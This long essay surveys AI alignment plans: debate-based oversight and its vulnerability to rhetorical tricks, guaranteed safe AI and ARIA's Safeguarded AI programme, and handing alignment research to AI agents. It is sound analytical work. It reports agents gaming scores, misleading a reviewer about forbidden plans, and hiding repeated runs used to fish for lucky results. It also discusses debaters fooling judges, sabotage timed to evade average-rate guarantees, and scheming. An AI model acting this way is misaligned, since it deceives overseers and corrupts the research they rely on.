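In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read an AI debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers used only tricks that had worked on at least one AI judge, so a typical trick might have less effect. But training would select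 tricks in much the same way, and for far longer.

Debate can still help people judge more accurately. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on unfamiliar science and technology topics, about half of whom started with a false belief. Each person chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas hearing from a single AI adviser didn't help. But guessing would score 50%, so people who judge this way are far from giving the reliable verdicts the safety case needs. Groups using weighted votes did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

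These judges were members of the public reading short debates, while a developer could train specialists and ask them much narrower questions. The developer would also need models to imitate the judges, since people can't read every debate. Among AI judges, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%. That drop could be chance.

The most encouraging result comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the judge worked alone, the model learned to fool it, and its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. When a critic also argued against each answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when training used the correct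 answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first figure and the last.

This is good evidence that debate can improve a training signal, but little evidence that it can achieve the very low error rates in the safety case, since the best debate-trained model still got a quarter of the problems wrong. Most of those were presumably honest mistakes, but they all count as failures of honesty because Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers.

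The critic also needed a limit of 150 words or fewer. Without one, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because length swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably end with the players tricking the judge unless developers restrict the players. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

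The critic's success connects two of the assumptions, that the judge is sound and that the debaters explore thoroughly. Thorough exploration leads the debaters towards honesty if the judge is sound, but it also makes them more likely to find any weakness the judge has. Better exploration could make the agent worse, so a developer shouldn't assess the two assumptions separately. Judges are at about level 4. They have been tested in the laboratory on simple debates, and they have known weaknesses.

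### One error rate connects the claims

The four claims all concern the agent's error rate and can each hold to different degrees, so a better result on one allows a weaker result on another. An assessor who simply gave each claim a probability and multiplied would miss this trade-off.

The figures in this table are invented. The second column combines the first three claims, and the third column is about the fourth claim.

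| Limit on the error rate | Chance that the agent stays within it | Chance that the setting can tolerate it | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% | 95% | 29% |
| 0.5% | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| 2% | 80% | 40% | 32% |

If the developer fixes the limit in advance, the best choice is 0.5%, and the case has a 48% chance of holding. But safety only requires the setting to tolerate the agent's actual error rate. There is a 30% chance that the rate is below 0.1%, which the setting can almost certainly tolerate. There is another 30% chance that it lies between 0.1% and 0.5%, and a 20% chance that it lies between 0.5% and 2%. The chance that the setting can cope is therefore at least

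0.3 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 ≈ 0.60

Applying the same limit to every claim made the case look weaker than it was. To benefit from the difference, the developer has to measure both the error rate and the tolerance, then base the case on the results.

The same trade-off appears in the theorem. For arguments with sensitivity ρ and *d* levels, it allows each of its two conditions to fail on at most a share ε / ρ^(d+1) of questions. Suppose ρ is 4, there are three levels, and the setting tolerates a 1% error rate. Then 5ε is 1%, so ε is 0.2% and each condition may fail on at most one question in 128,000. If the setting tolerated 10%, the limit would be one in 12,800, and the theorem's estimate of the computing power Bob needs would fall a hundredfold. Training might still work if the conditions failed more often than this, but the proof would not cover it.

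Buhl and colleagues also give a formula for the total damage over time, compared with a perfectly aligned agent. Let D be the most damage one decision can do, k the number of decisions between retrainings, T the total number of decisions, and e the error rate at equilibrium. Ignoring constant factors, the damage is at most about

D × k × √T + D × e × T

The first term comes from drift between retrainings, and the second from errors that training never removes. If k is 100 and e is 1%, the two terms are equal after 100 million decisions. Until then, retraining more often is a good way to reduce the damage. Beyond that point, it helps less and less, and the developer needs a lower error rate or a setting where each mistake does less harm.

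All this treats the error rate as an average, which can hide a serious problem. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.5% of them are bad, and sabotaging a paper takes 25 bad actions. An average run has five bad actions, and if errors are independent, the chance of 25 in one run is less than one in a billion. But an agent that chose when to misbehave could commit 25 in every fifth run and none in the others. It could then sabotage up to a fifth of its papers with the same average error rate of 0.5%.

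Halving the error rate, or redesigning the work so that sabotage takes 50 bad actions, would reduce that to a tenth. A limit that holds in every run would be better. The protocol of Li and colleagues could therefore matter a lot for the fourth claim, because it replaces an average guarantee with one for each question. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about each error, and they reset the data centre so that runs can't coordinate. But an agent that can recognise a good opportunity from the task itself could still concentrate its errors in one run.

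### Adding other arguments

To address these doubts, Buhl and colleagues propose combining debate with other independent arguments, such as tests that tempt a model to misbehave or evidence from inside the network. Irving and Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the sketch, have since helped to found Resolution, a research organisation that takes the same approach. Its founders expect that any of its research bets could fail and hope that any one success would add confidence.

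How much a second argument adds depends on whether it would catch the cases that the first one missed. Barrett and colleagues give a formula for this. If C is the claim that the system is safe, E₁ the first piece of evidence and E₂ the second, then

P(C | E₁ and E₂) ÷ P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) ÷ P(E₂ | E₁)

Suppose the debate argument leaves a developer 60% confident that an agent is safe. The agent then passes a sabotage test, which safe agents pass 95% of the time. If an unsafe agent that had got through debate training would pass only 20% of the time, the developer's confidence rises to 88%. If the unsafe agent would pass 80% of the time, because the skills it uses to fool a judge also help it pass the test, the same result raises confidence only to 64%.

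Such tests already exist. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues checked whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed cases. Such sabotage is the kind of harm that concerns Buhl and colleagues. For a model that can recognise tests, the 64% calculation is closer to the truth than the 88% one.

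AI companies have promised safety cases but have not clearly shown how to complete one for alignment. Buhl and colleagues report that by May 2025, Google DeepMind had committed to producing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to similar documents. Irving told 80,000 Hours that all three companies were relying on some mix of character training, scalable oversight and close monitoring. He thinks this could work but knows of no strong argument that it will be enough for superhuman systems.

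## Guaranteed safe AI: world model, specification and verifier

Buhl and colleagues would accept a small error rate from a system trained by debate. Guaranteed safe AI aims for something stronger, a mathematical proof that limits how likely a system is to do harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave this name to a family of agendas that combine three parts:

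- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI want proofs because testing can reveal a dangerous fault but can't show that none remains. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

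### How the parts produce a guarantee

Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam whose wall is 10 metres high (all the numbers are invented). The world model is one equation:

level next hour = level now + inflow − release

The model also assumes that the river never raises the water level by more than 3 centimetres in an hour, and that the gates can always let out that much. The specification is that the water never rises above 10 metres. The AI's rule is to let out 3 centimetres an hour whenever the level is above 9 metres.

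The verifier can prove that this rule is safe if the level starts at 9 metres or lower. When the level is at or below 9 metres, it can rise by at most 3 centimetres in an hour, to 9.03 metres. Above 9 metres, the release is at least as large as the inflow, so the water can't rise. The level therefore never passes 9.03 metres for any inflow the model allows, whereas a test could have covered only some of those inflows.

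The model may be wrong, of course. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the system meets the specification with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

This is the chain rule again, with ε as the chance of an error given that none has happened yet. If a storm too big for the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of arriving in any hour, the guarantee is 99.8% for a day but only 42% for a year. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest certifying a system for a limited period, after which it has to pass again or shut down. Renewing the dam's certificate every day improves the annual figure only if the operators use new information, such as a weather forecast, to make the model more accurate. Otherwise the figure is still 0.9976^365, or 42%.

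A gap that the engineers know about therefore weakens the guarantee by an amount they can calculate. A gap they don't know about can make it worthless:

- World model: a fallen tree jams the gates. The proof is still valid, but it is about a dam whose gates always open.
- Specification: the AI opens the gates suddenly and floods a village downstream. The level behind the wall stayed below 10 metres, so the system met its specification.
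- Verifier: the engineers simulate a thousand days and find no flood. They have an ordinary test result and no guarantee.

Improving one part doesn't repair another. A faster verifier would still have certified the dam with the jammed gates. A monitor can catch some of these gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend one that compares events with the model and hands control to a simpler backup when they diverge. At the dam, a sensor would show the water rising while the gates were supposedly open. The warning has to come early enough for the backup to act, and the backup has to be safe as well, since nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car.

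Each part comes in stronger and weaker versions. Dalrymple and colleagues rank these by how much safety they would provide if they worked, so a version can rank high even if nobody has built it.

| Part | A low level | A middle level | The top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
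| Specification (0 to 7) | 2: rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | 4: a logical formula in which neural networks define some of the terms | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every possible input if it ran for ever | 10: a proven limit on the risk, with a proof short enough for people to check |

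"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A system's world model can also mix levels, with an exact model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues raise the main objections to their own proposal. The first is that the world may be too complicated or chaotic to model accurately. A general-purpose AI affects people, companies and economies, which are harder to model than a dam.

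They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is no stronger than the model justifies. This avoids overstating the guarantee but may leave it weak, as with the dam's 42%.

They also argue that an AI system is most dangerous if it can reliably carry out complicated plans. It could do so only if accurate prediction were possible, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But such a model might exist only inside a neural network, and a guarantee needs one that people can trust. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and trustworthiness may conflict when the model has to predict human behaviour.

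The proposed way to deal with unpredictable human behaviour is to list everything a person might do, without predicting which they will do, and to require a proof that the system is safe in every case. A longer list makes the systems that pass safer, but fewer systems can pass. For example, if the list includes a pedestrian stepping into the road anywhere at any moment, a self-driving car could meet the requirement only by driving very slowly.

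Finally, they point out that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. This is a real advantage, because AI companies rarely state their assumptions. But strategies differ in how much they assume. For example, resetting a data centre after each run, as Buhl and colleagues propose, requires assumptions about the data centre but not about the economy.

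### Can anyone define harm?

A specification for a chatbot might forbid harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on the life of the person who receives it, and people would sometimes disagree about whether anyone was harmed. Developers could use a measurable substitute for harm, but one that tracks harm well in ordinary use may stop doing so once an AI system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. They could also try to learn the specification from people's choices, but most kinds of data fit several accounts of what people want, however much data there is.

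Goodhart's law probably applies to world models too. Storms occur regardless of the mistakes in the dam's model, but a capable AI trained to get plans past a verifier might find plans that look safe only because the world model is wrong. The formula with ε would then be too optimistic, unless ε describes the plans the AI actually chooses.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using stricter rules than safety requires, such as giving the AI no incentive to influence the outside world. They also suggest specifying the behaviour of a whole system rather than each component. For example, engineers can define a collision mathematically, even though nobody can define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. They note that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective. That is fair, but a proof checker, unlike a person judging an answer, can't detect a harm that nobody wrote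 down.

### Can anyone check a large neural network?

Proving even simple properties of software has required scarce, specialised labour, and a large neural network is much harder to analyse than ordinary code. Dalrymple and colleagues propose having AI do this work. Finding a proof is hard, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it, so nobody has to understand the proof or trust the AI that found it.

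Developers could also avoid proving anything about the network as a whole. The verifier could check each output before it takes effect. For example, a dam's safety system could check each hour's water release without examining how the AI chose it. Developers could also replace the network with ordinary software that does the same job and is easier to verify. Both approaches reduce the verifier's task but still need a good world model and specification. The hardware also has to match its description, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the machines' physical properties.

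### The gatekeeper programme

The £59m Safeguarded AI programme, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to build these parts. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, describes a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the consequences of another AI's actions and keep them within agreed limits. Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to refute a claim made by sceptics.

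| Technical area | Sceptics' claim | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify real-world safety | Tools that let experts who aren't mathematicians model systems such as power grids |
| Machine learning | An AI that provably meets a specification wouldn't be competitive | A trained controller that has proven safety limits and still beats uncertified ones in simulation |
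| Applications | Nobody would use it | An organisation that runs such a system in real operation |

Dalrymple wrote that any one of these demonstrations would make the programme worthwhile, and that all three together would show a viable path to safe transformative AI. So the programme could be worthwhile even if two of the demonstrations failed, but the path depended on all three succeeding.

The path also needed a global scientific consensus, which none of the technical areas could build. The countries and companies developing AI would have to believe that gatekeepers could reduce the danger from rogue AI to an acceptable level within 15 years, and that AI kept inside gatekeepers would deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. In Dalrymple's simplified model, each of them would then have good reason to hold back as long as the others did. He estimated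 that the perceived figures at the time were about 30 years and 3%, and hoped that a successful programme would change them to 13 years and 6%, which would clear both thresholds only narrowly.

The first applications were also meant to be relatively easy. Dalrymple looked for problems that scientists already understood, could measure well and could predict in principle, and that people already managed by other means. This was sensible for a first demonstration, but a certified power grid would have been weak evidence that the method works for a general-purpose AI.

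### What ARIA dropped

In 2025, after paying a handful of teams to develop proposals, ARIA invited bids for a single £18m grant for all the machine-learning work, but it never awarded the grant. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple said that every recent frontier model had been more capable than he had expected. He thought that general models would soon provide many of the capabilities the grant was meant to fund, and that he would probably have turned down every applicant. When a colleague suggested stopping the selection immediately, he quickly agreed.

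Nora Ammann later succeeded him as programme director. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she moved the £18m to the first technical area, now called Tooling. She also judged that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would work to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

ARIA cancelled a planned funding call for physical applications such as energy networks. Its programme web page, *Safeguarded AI*, also attributes the change to AI progress having disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper restrains only the people who use one, so a certified alternative doesn't stop people from using a dangerous model that anyone can download.

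Cybersecurity suits formal methods better than most subjects. An attack over a network consists of data arriving at a machine, so in principle engineers can describe every way an attacker could get in. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20m call for proposals, asked teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. They work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build, one for a separate team to attack the result, and one to review. The agency has since funded eight projects, including work on containing AI agents. These could be very useful, but a proven firewall is different from the gatekeeper in the original plan, so its success would be little evidence that the plan works.

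### Proofs now arrive in days

The capability Dalrymple expected to get from outside did arrive, at least for mathematics. The change is large compared with earlier work. According to ARIA's call, verifying seL4, the 9,300-line core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its AI agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, in 11 days. The agents used a general-purpose model, not one built for proofs, but they needed a special platform to coordinate them and occasional direction from a researcher.

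Two months later, 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours, using general tools and with no researcher steering them (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). The new proof was one-seventh as long and took a third as many output tokens, the units of text that a model writes.

A much longer project came between those two. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, took 24 days to write the checked version, which is 43.1 million lines long. They found 34 noteworthy places where the published argument needed repair.

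These results largely answer the objection that proofs take too much labour. They are weaker evidence on whether anyone can prove that a large neural network is safe, because mathematicians had already proved both theorems on paper, whereas nobody has written down why a given network behaves well. AI systems can now prove new theorems too, but however skilled they are, they can't prove that an unsafe network is safe.

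Ammann accepts that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She hopes to use certificates instead, which are hard to find but much easier to check. The classic certificate is a quantity that always falls until the system settles, like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl. Such a quantity shows that the system is stable, and a checker can confirm this without following every path the system might take. AI can search for the quantity, and its mistakes do no harm because the checker will reject them.

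### Models and specifications have not kept pace

Martin's agents received 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, along with the definitions and 47 lemmas already proved in the earlier project. An AI system in the world doesn't come with such a list, so someone has to decide what to prove about it.

Even in mathematics, writing the right statement takes care. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians' use of Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false because it allows the numbers to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 recent OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

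Anthropic avoided this problem by having a program confirm that its final statement matched the one in Mathlib, the standard library, which human experts check carefully. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) had AI agents compare the intermediate results with the published papers and found that many differ. These differences don't threaten the theorem, because Lean checks that the intermediate results lead to the final one. People have to check only the final statement and the definitions it uses.

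That can still be a lot of work. The statement of Axiom's theorem depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. The post argues that the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom proved it. If a mistaken definition had left a real group off the list, the claim that the list is complete would be false, and the proof should have failed.

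A safety specification usually lacks this protection. If it omits a type of harm, the system has less to avoid and the proof becomes easier. The dam's specification left out the village downstream, and the proof still succeeded. A successful proof is therefore some evidence that a mathematical statement is right, but hardly any evidence that a safety specification is complete.

The same pattern appears in software. ARIA's call cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, for which AI models had to write programs in languages designed for verification and prove them correct. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus/Rust and 27% in Lean. Today's models would probably do much better, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that they could write good specifications, because the benchmark supplies them.

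World models are underdeveloped even for computers, which people designed. The call notes that the behaviour of a processor's instructions is typically defined only in prose, in documents hundreds of pages long, and that ambiguities are discovered when two versions of a processor behave differently. The call also excludes attacks that begin with a deceived employee, a compromised supplier or a badly configured system. It estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even a flawless proof about the software would not cover most of the damage.

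When a system involves people and institutions, much of the work is finding out what to model. One ARIA team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain before choosing applications, and is still building and testing with industrial partners. AI can help by proposing specifications or finding cases where two specifications conflict. But no tool like Lean, which checks mathematical proofs, can detect that the team forgot to ask about something.

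Models and specifications are mature for narrow systems such as aircraft controllers, where engineers have long written adequate ones. For a general-purpose AI working among people, both are at about level 2 on the readiness scale, roughly where they were in 2024. Meanwhile, finding proofs of stated theorems has gone from a research problem to a routine task. Ammann similarly writes of her programme that as AI takes over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit.

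### One part arrives while another recedes

ARIA got one part of its plan from AI companies without paying for it. The companies had strong commercial reasons to build models that reason and write code well, and those models turned out to be good at proofs too. It is reasonable to expect this kind of help when many other people want the same part. Nobody had a comparable reason to build an international consensus on gatekeepers, and no company could have built one alone.

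Fast AI progress probably drove both changes, since it produced the provers early and left governments less time to agree. When a common cause helps one part of a plan and harms another, multiplying the parts' separate probabilities overstates the plan's chance of success.

In this invented example, fast and slow progress are equally likely, and the two parts are independent once the pace is known.

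| Pace of AI progress | General models supply the machine learning in time | Consensus forms in time | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Slow | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Average | 60% | 30% | 12% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 18%, which is 1.5 times the correct 12%. If progress turns out to be fast, the chance of getting the technical part rises from 60% to 90%, but the chance of getting both parts falls from 12% to 9%. An assessor who followed only the technical news would think the plan had become more likely to succeed.

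A part that comes from outside also brings conditions. Ammann lists how much AI can help as an open question, because it depends on how aligned and reliable the models are, and she is watching whether they will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. A misaligned or unreliable model poses little risk when it writes proofs, because the checker rejects bad ones. However, Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind that can let a false proof through. The risk is larger if the models also help write the world model and the specification, because a misaligned model could leave something out and no checker would catch the omission.

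## Plans that hand alignment research to AI systems

A more ambitious plan is to give AI all of alignment research, not just proofs. Developers would first build an AI that is about as good at this research as the best human experts and trustworthy enough to use. Many copies of it would then work out how to align systems far more capable than themselves.

OpenAI adopted this plan in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team before anyone could find out whether the plan's technical parts would work. Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing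 power and that safety had come second to products.

Work on the idea continued after the team ended. Leike moved to Anthropic, and in August 2026 Anthropic wrote that automating alignment research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, because safety research has to keep pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was a few years away. Both forecasts are about AI research in general, including work to make models more capable.

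AI systems already do some of that work. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. According to The Decoder, Anthropic believes Claude can handle the incremental work between major breakthroughs, with people making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Anthropic added that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help.

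### What has to go right

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith examined the plan in a 2025 essay. He calls the AI it needs an "alignment MVP", a term based on Leike's work (MVP stands for "minimum viable product"). The plan has at least four parts:

- The AI can do alignment research as well as the best human experts.
- It really tries, and doesn't sabotage the work or hold back its best ideas.
- People can tell its good results from its bad ones.
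- There is enough time, computing power and staff to do the research and use the results.

Carlsmith adds that research at this level has to be enough to solve the problem. If it isn't, people would have to avoid building superintelligence or find a way to enhance human researchers. The AI might also do poor research because alignment is a young field with few good examples to train on, or because a company doesn't bother with the tedious work of adapting a model to the job.

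He argues for this route anyway because building an alignment MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and is probably easier. An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research safely, so it would itself count as an alignment MVP. If people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP and then have its help. The argument holds only if they finish the MVP before relying on it. Carlsmith acknowledges that much of the resistance to the plan comes from people who expect developers to use AI that isn't aligned well enough.

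Honesty and checking can partly replace each other, but the plan fails if people can neither trust the AI nor check its work. If they could check every result thoroughly, they could use research even from an AI that wanted to deceive them. Carlsmith therefore sees three ways to deal with scheming, in which an AI secretly works towards its own goals. Developers could use AIs without long-term goals, find and remove the scheming, or accept work from AIs that might be scheming only where the checks are very strong. He calls the last option very dangerous and would use it only until researchers could rule out scheming.

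### Which research people can check

People can evaluate research by examining the result or the process that produced it. With a human colleague they usually do both, since they have good reason to think the colleague is trying to get the right answer. They have less evidence that an AI is trying to get the right answer, so they have to rely more on the result.

How well this works depends on the research. Carlsmith divides it by how people judge it:

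| Kind of research | How people judge it | Examples in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a number | A score goes up | Reducing how often a model flatters users |
| Empirical science | Experiments, predictions and sometimes mathematics | Finding out what happens inside a network |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Identifying new dangers, choosing a strategy, writing a safety case |

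The categories depend on how research can be checked, not on how difficult its ideas are. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith wouldn't call it conceptual research because people could test its predictions. His examples of conceptual research are philosophy, forecasts of the distant future and some political debates, where experts have disagreed for a very long time.

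Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first. AI systems could run huge numbers of experiments on ways of judging AI work, such as debate, or on tools for detecting deception. People would then use the best of these methods to check conceptual research. This order works only if developers can build the first trustworthy AI researcher without a lot of conceptual research by AI. Otherwise they would need a trustworthy AI to build one. Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that the empirical work already under way is most of what they need.

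### Objections to the order

One objection is that empirical science depends on conceptual thinking too. An experiment that measures the wrong thing can give the same misleading answer every time somebody repeats it. Carlsmith replies that further experiments can usually help settle such a question once somebody has raised it. That seems right, but somebody has to raise it first. A researcher can examine a gap in an argument if an AI points it out, but has nothing to examine if the AI reports that nothing is missing.

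Developers following this plan also can't postpone all the conceptual research. Before they rely on the first AI researcher, they have to decide whether experiments on weaker models, interviews with the new model and readings from inside its network together give them good reason to trust it. Carlsmith agrees that this is at least partly a conceptual task, but he thinks people could do it without much AI help, which may be his most important disagreement with the critics.

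He is somewhat reassured by commercial incentives. Companies that want AI to find drugs or design products also need to know whether its work is good, so they will pay for better ways to check it. For similar reasons, general models supplied the provers that guaranteed safe AI needed. But a drug company can recover from a bad result, and better ways to check AI's work might arrive only after AI has started to improve itself quickly.

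These plans also depend on which abilities AI systems gain first. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do alignment research at the level of top experts, so developers should have a period in which to use AI for this. But seizing power might take speed, numbers and cunning more than scientific insight, in which case dangerous systems could arrive before ones that can do the research.

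### Tests with a score to improve

Two 2026 trials gave AI agents real alignment problems. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, tested nine Claude agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The agents worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, a problem that the Superalignment team had worked on.

A method's score is the share of the performance gap between the weak and strong models that it recovers. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it trained on correct answers. A method that gets the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap and scores 0.5.

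Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a total cost of about $18,000. In the example, those scores correspond to being right 65% and 79% of the time.

The methods did less well elsewhere. When the researchers tested two of them on mathematics and programming problems, the best one worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics. When they tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they implemented it badly, because they tried only one simple way of getting the model's own preferences.

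The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In one trick, they changed a single answer, resubmitted everything and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On programming problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. The researchers could spot the tricks because they knew what an honest solution would look like.

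The August trial, by Chen and colleagues, also compared agents with people. For seven of its ten faults, 28 safety researchers proposed their own methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best agent method beat the best human one on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

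The comparison favoured the agents, who could try a method, see its score and improve it, while the people had one attempt. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which would have looked good by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people design the tests, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find.

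In another experiment from the same study, a weaker model aligned a stronger one, which is closer to the full plan. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This early version had received some, but not most, of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

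That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing its score on the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, so the result is weak evidence about faults the audit doesn't cover. The researchers also didn't check whether the gains would last through extensive later training on other tasks.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. The true rate could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and judged the suspected cases, so it could have missed tricks it was inclined to use. For faults with good benchmarks, automated alignment research is at about readiness level 5. Agents have succeeded on a model much like the intended one, but under rules and scores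 that people had carefully prepared.

### Tests that need a new idea

Agents do much worse when they have to invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which two models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that paper's technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each of the two models had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, a good existing method to beat and no internet access.

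On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. Correcting for the slowdown reduces the figure to 15%. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Fable 5 and Sol both made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs until one scored well by chance, and their notes show they knew this would inflate the score. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final account, and Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye conclude that people would have to check all such research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of having AI do it.

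Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, without saying so. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments, which suggests that making the method work was also difficult, not just coming up with the idea.

These models were newer than the agents in the April and August trials, so weaker models don't explain the difference. One reason for it is that Epoch AI set a higher human standard, a successful published method, whereas Wen and colleagues used a week's tuning and Chen and colleagues used single attempts. Another is that the agents in the alignment trials could win by combining and adjusting known ideas.

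A score was no help in the experiment that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' own authors to review what it wrote. One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credit for experiments.

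The reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them harsher, but the weaknesses were basic. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It tested promising ideas on small sets of hand-picked examples, dropped them when they failed, and presented the failures as findings. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

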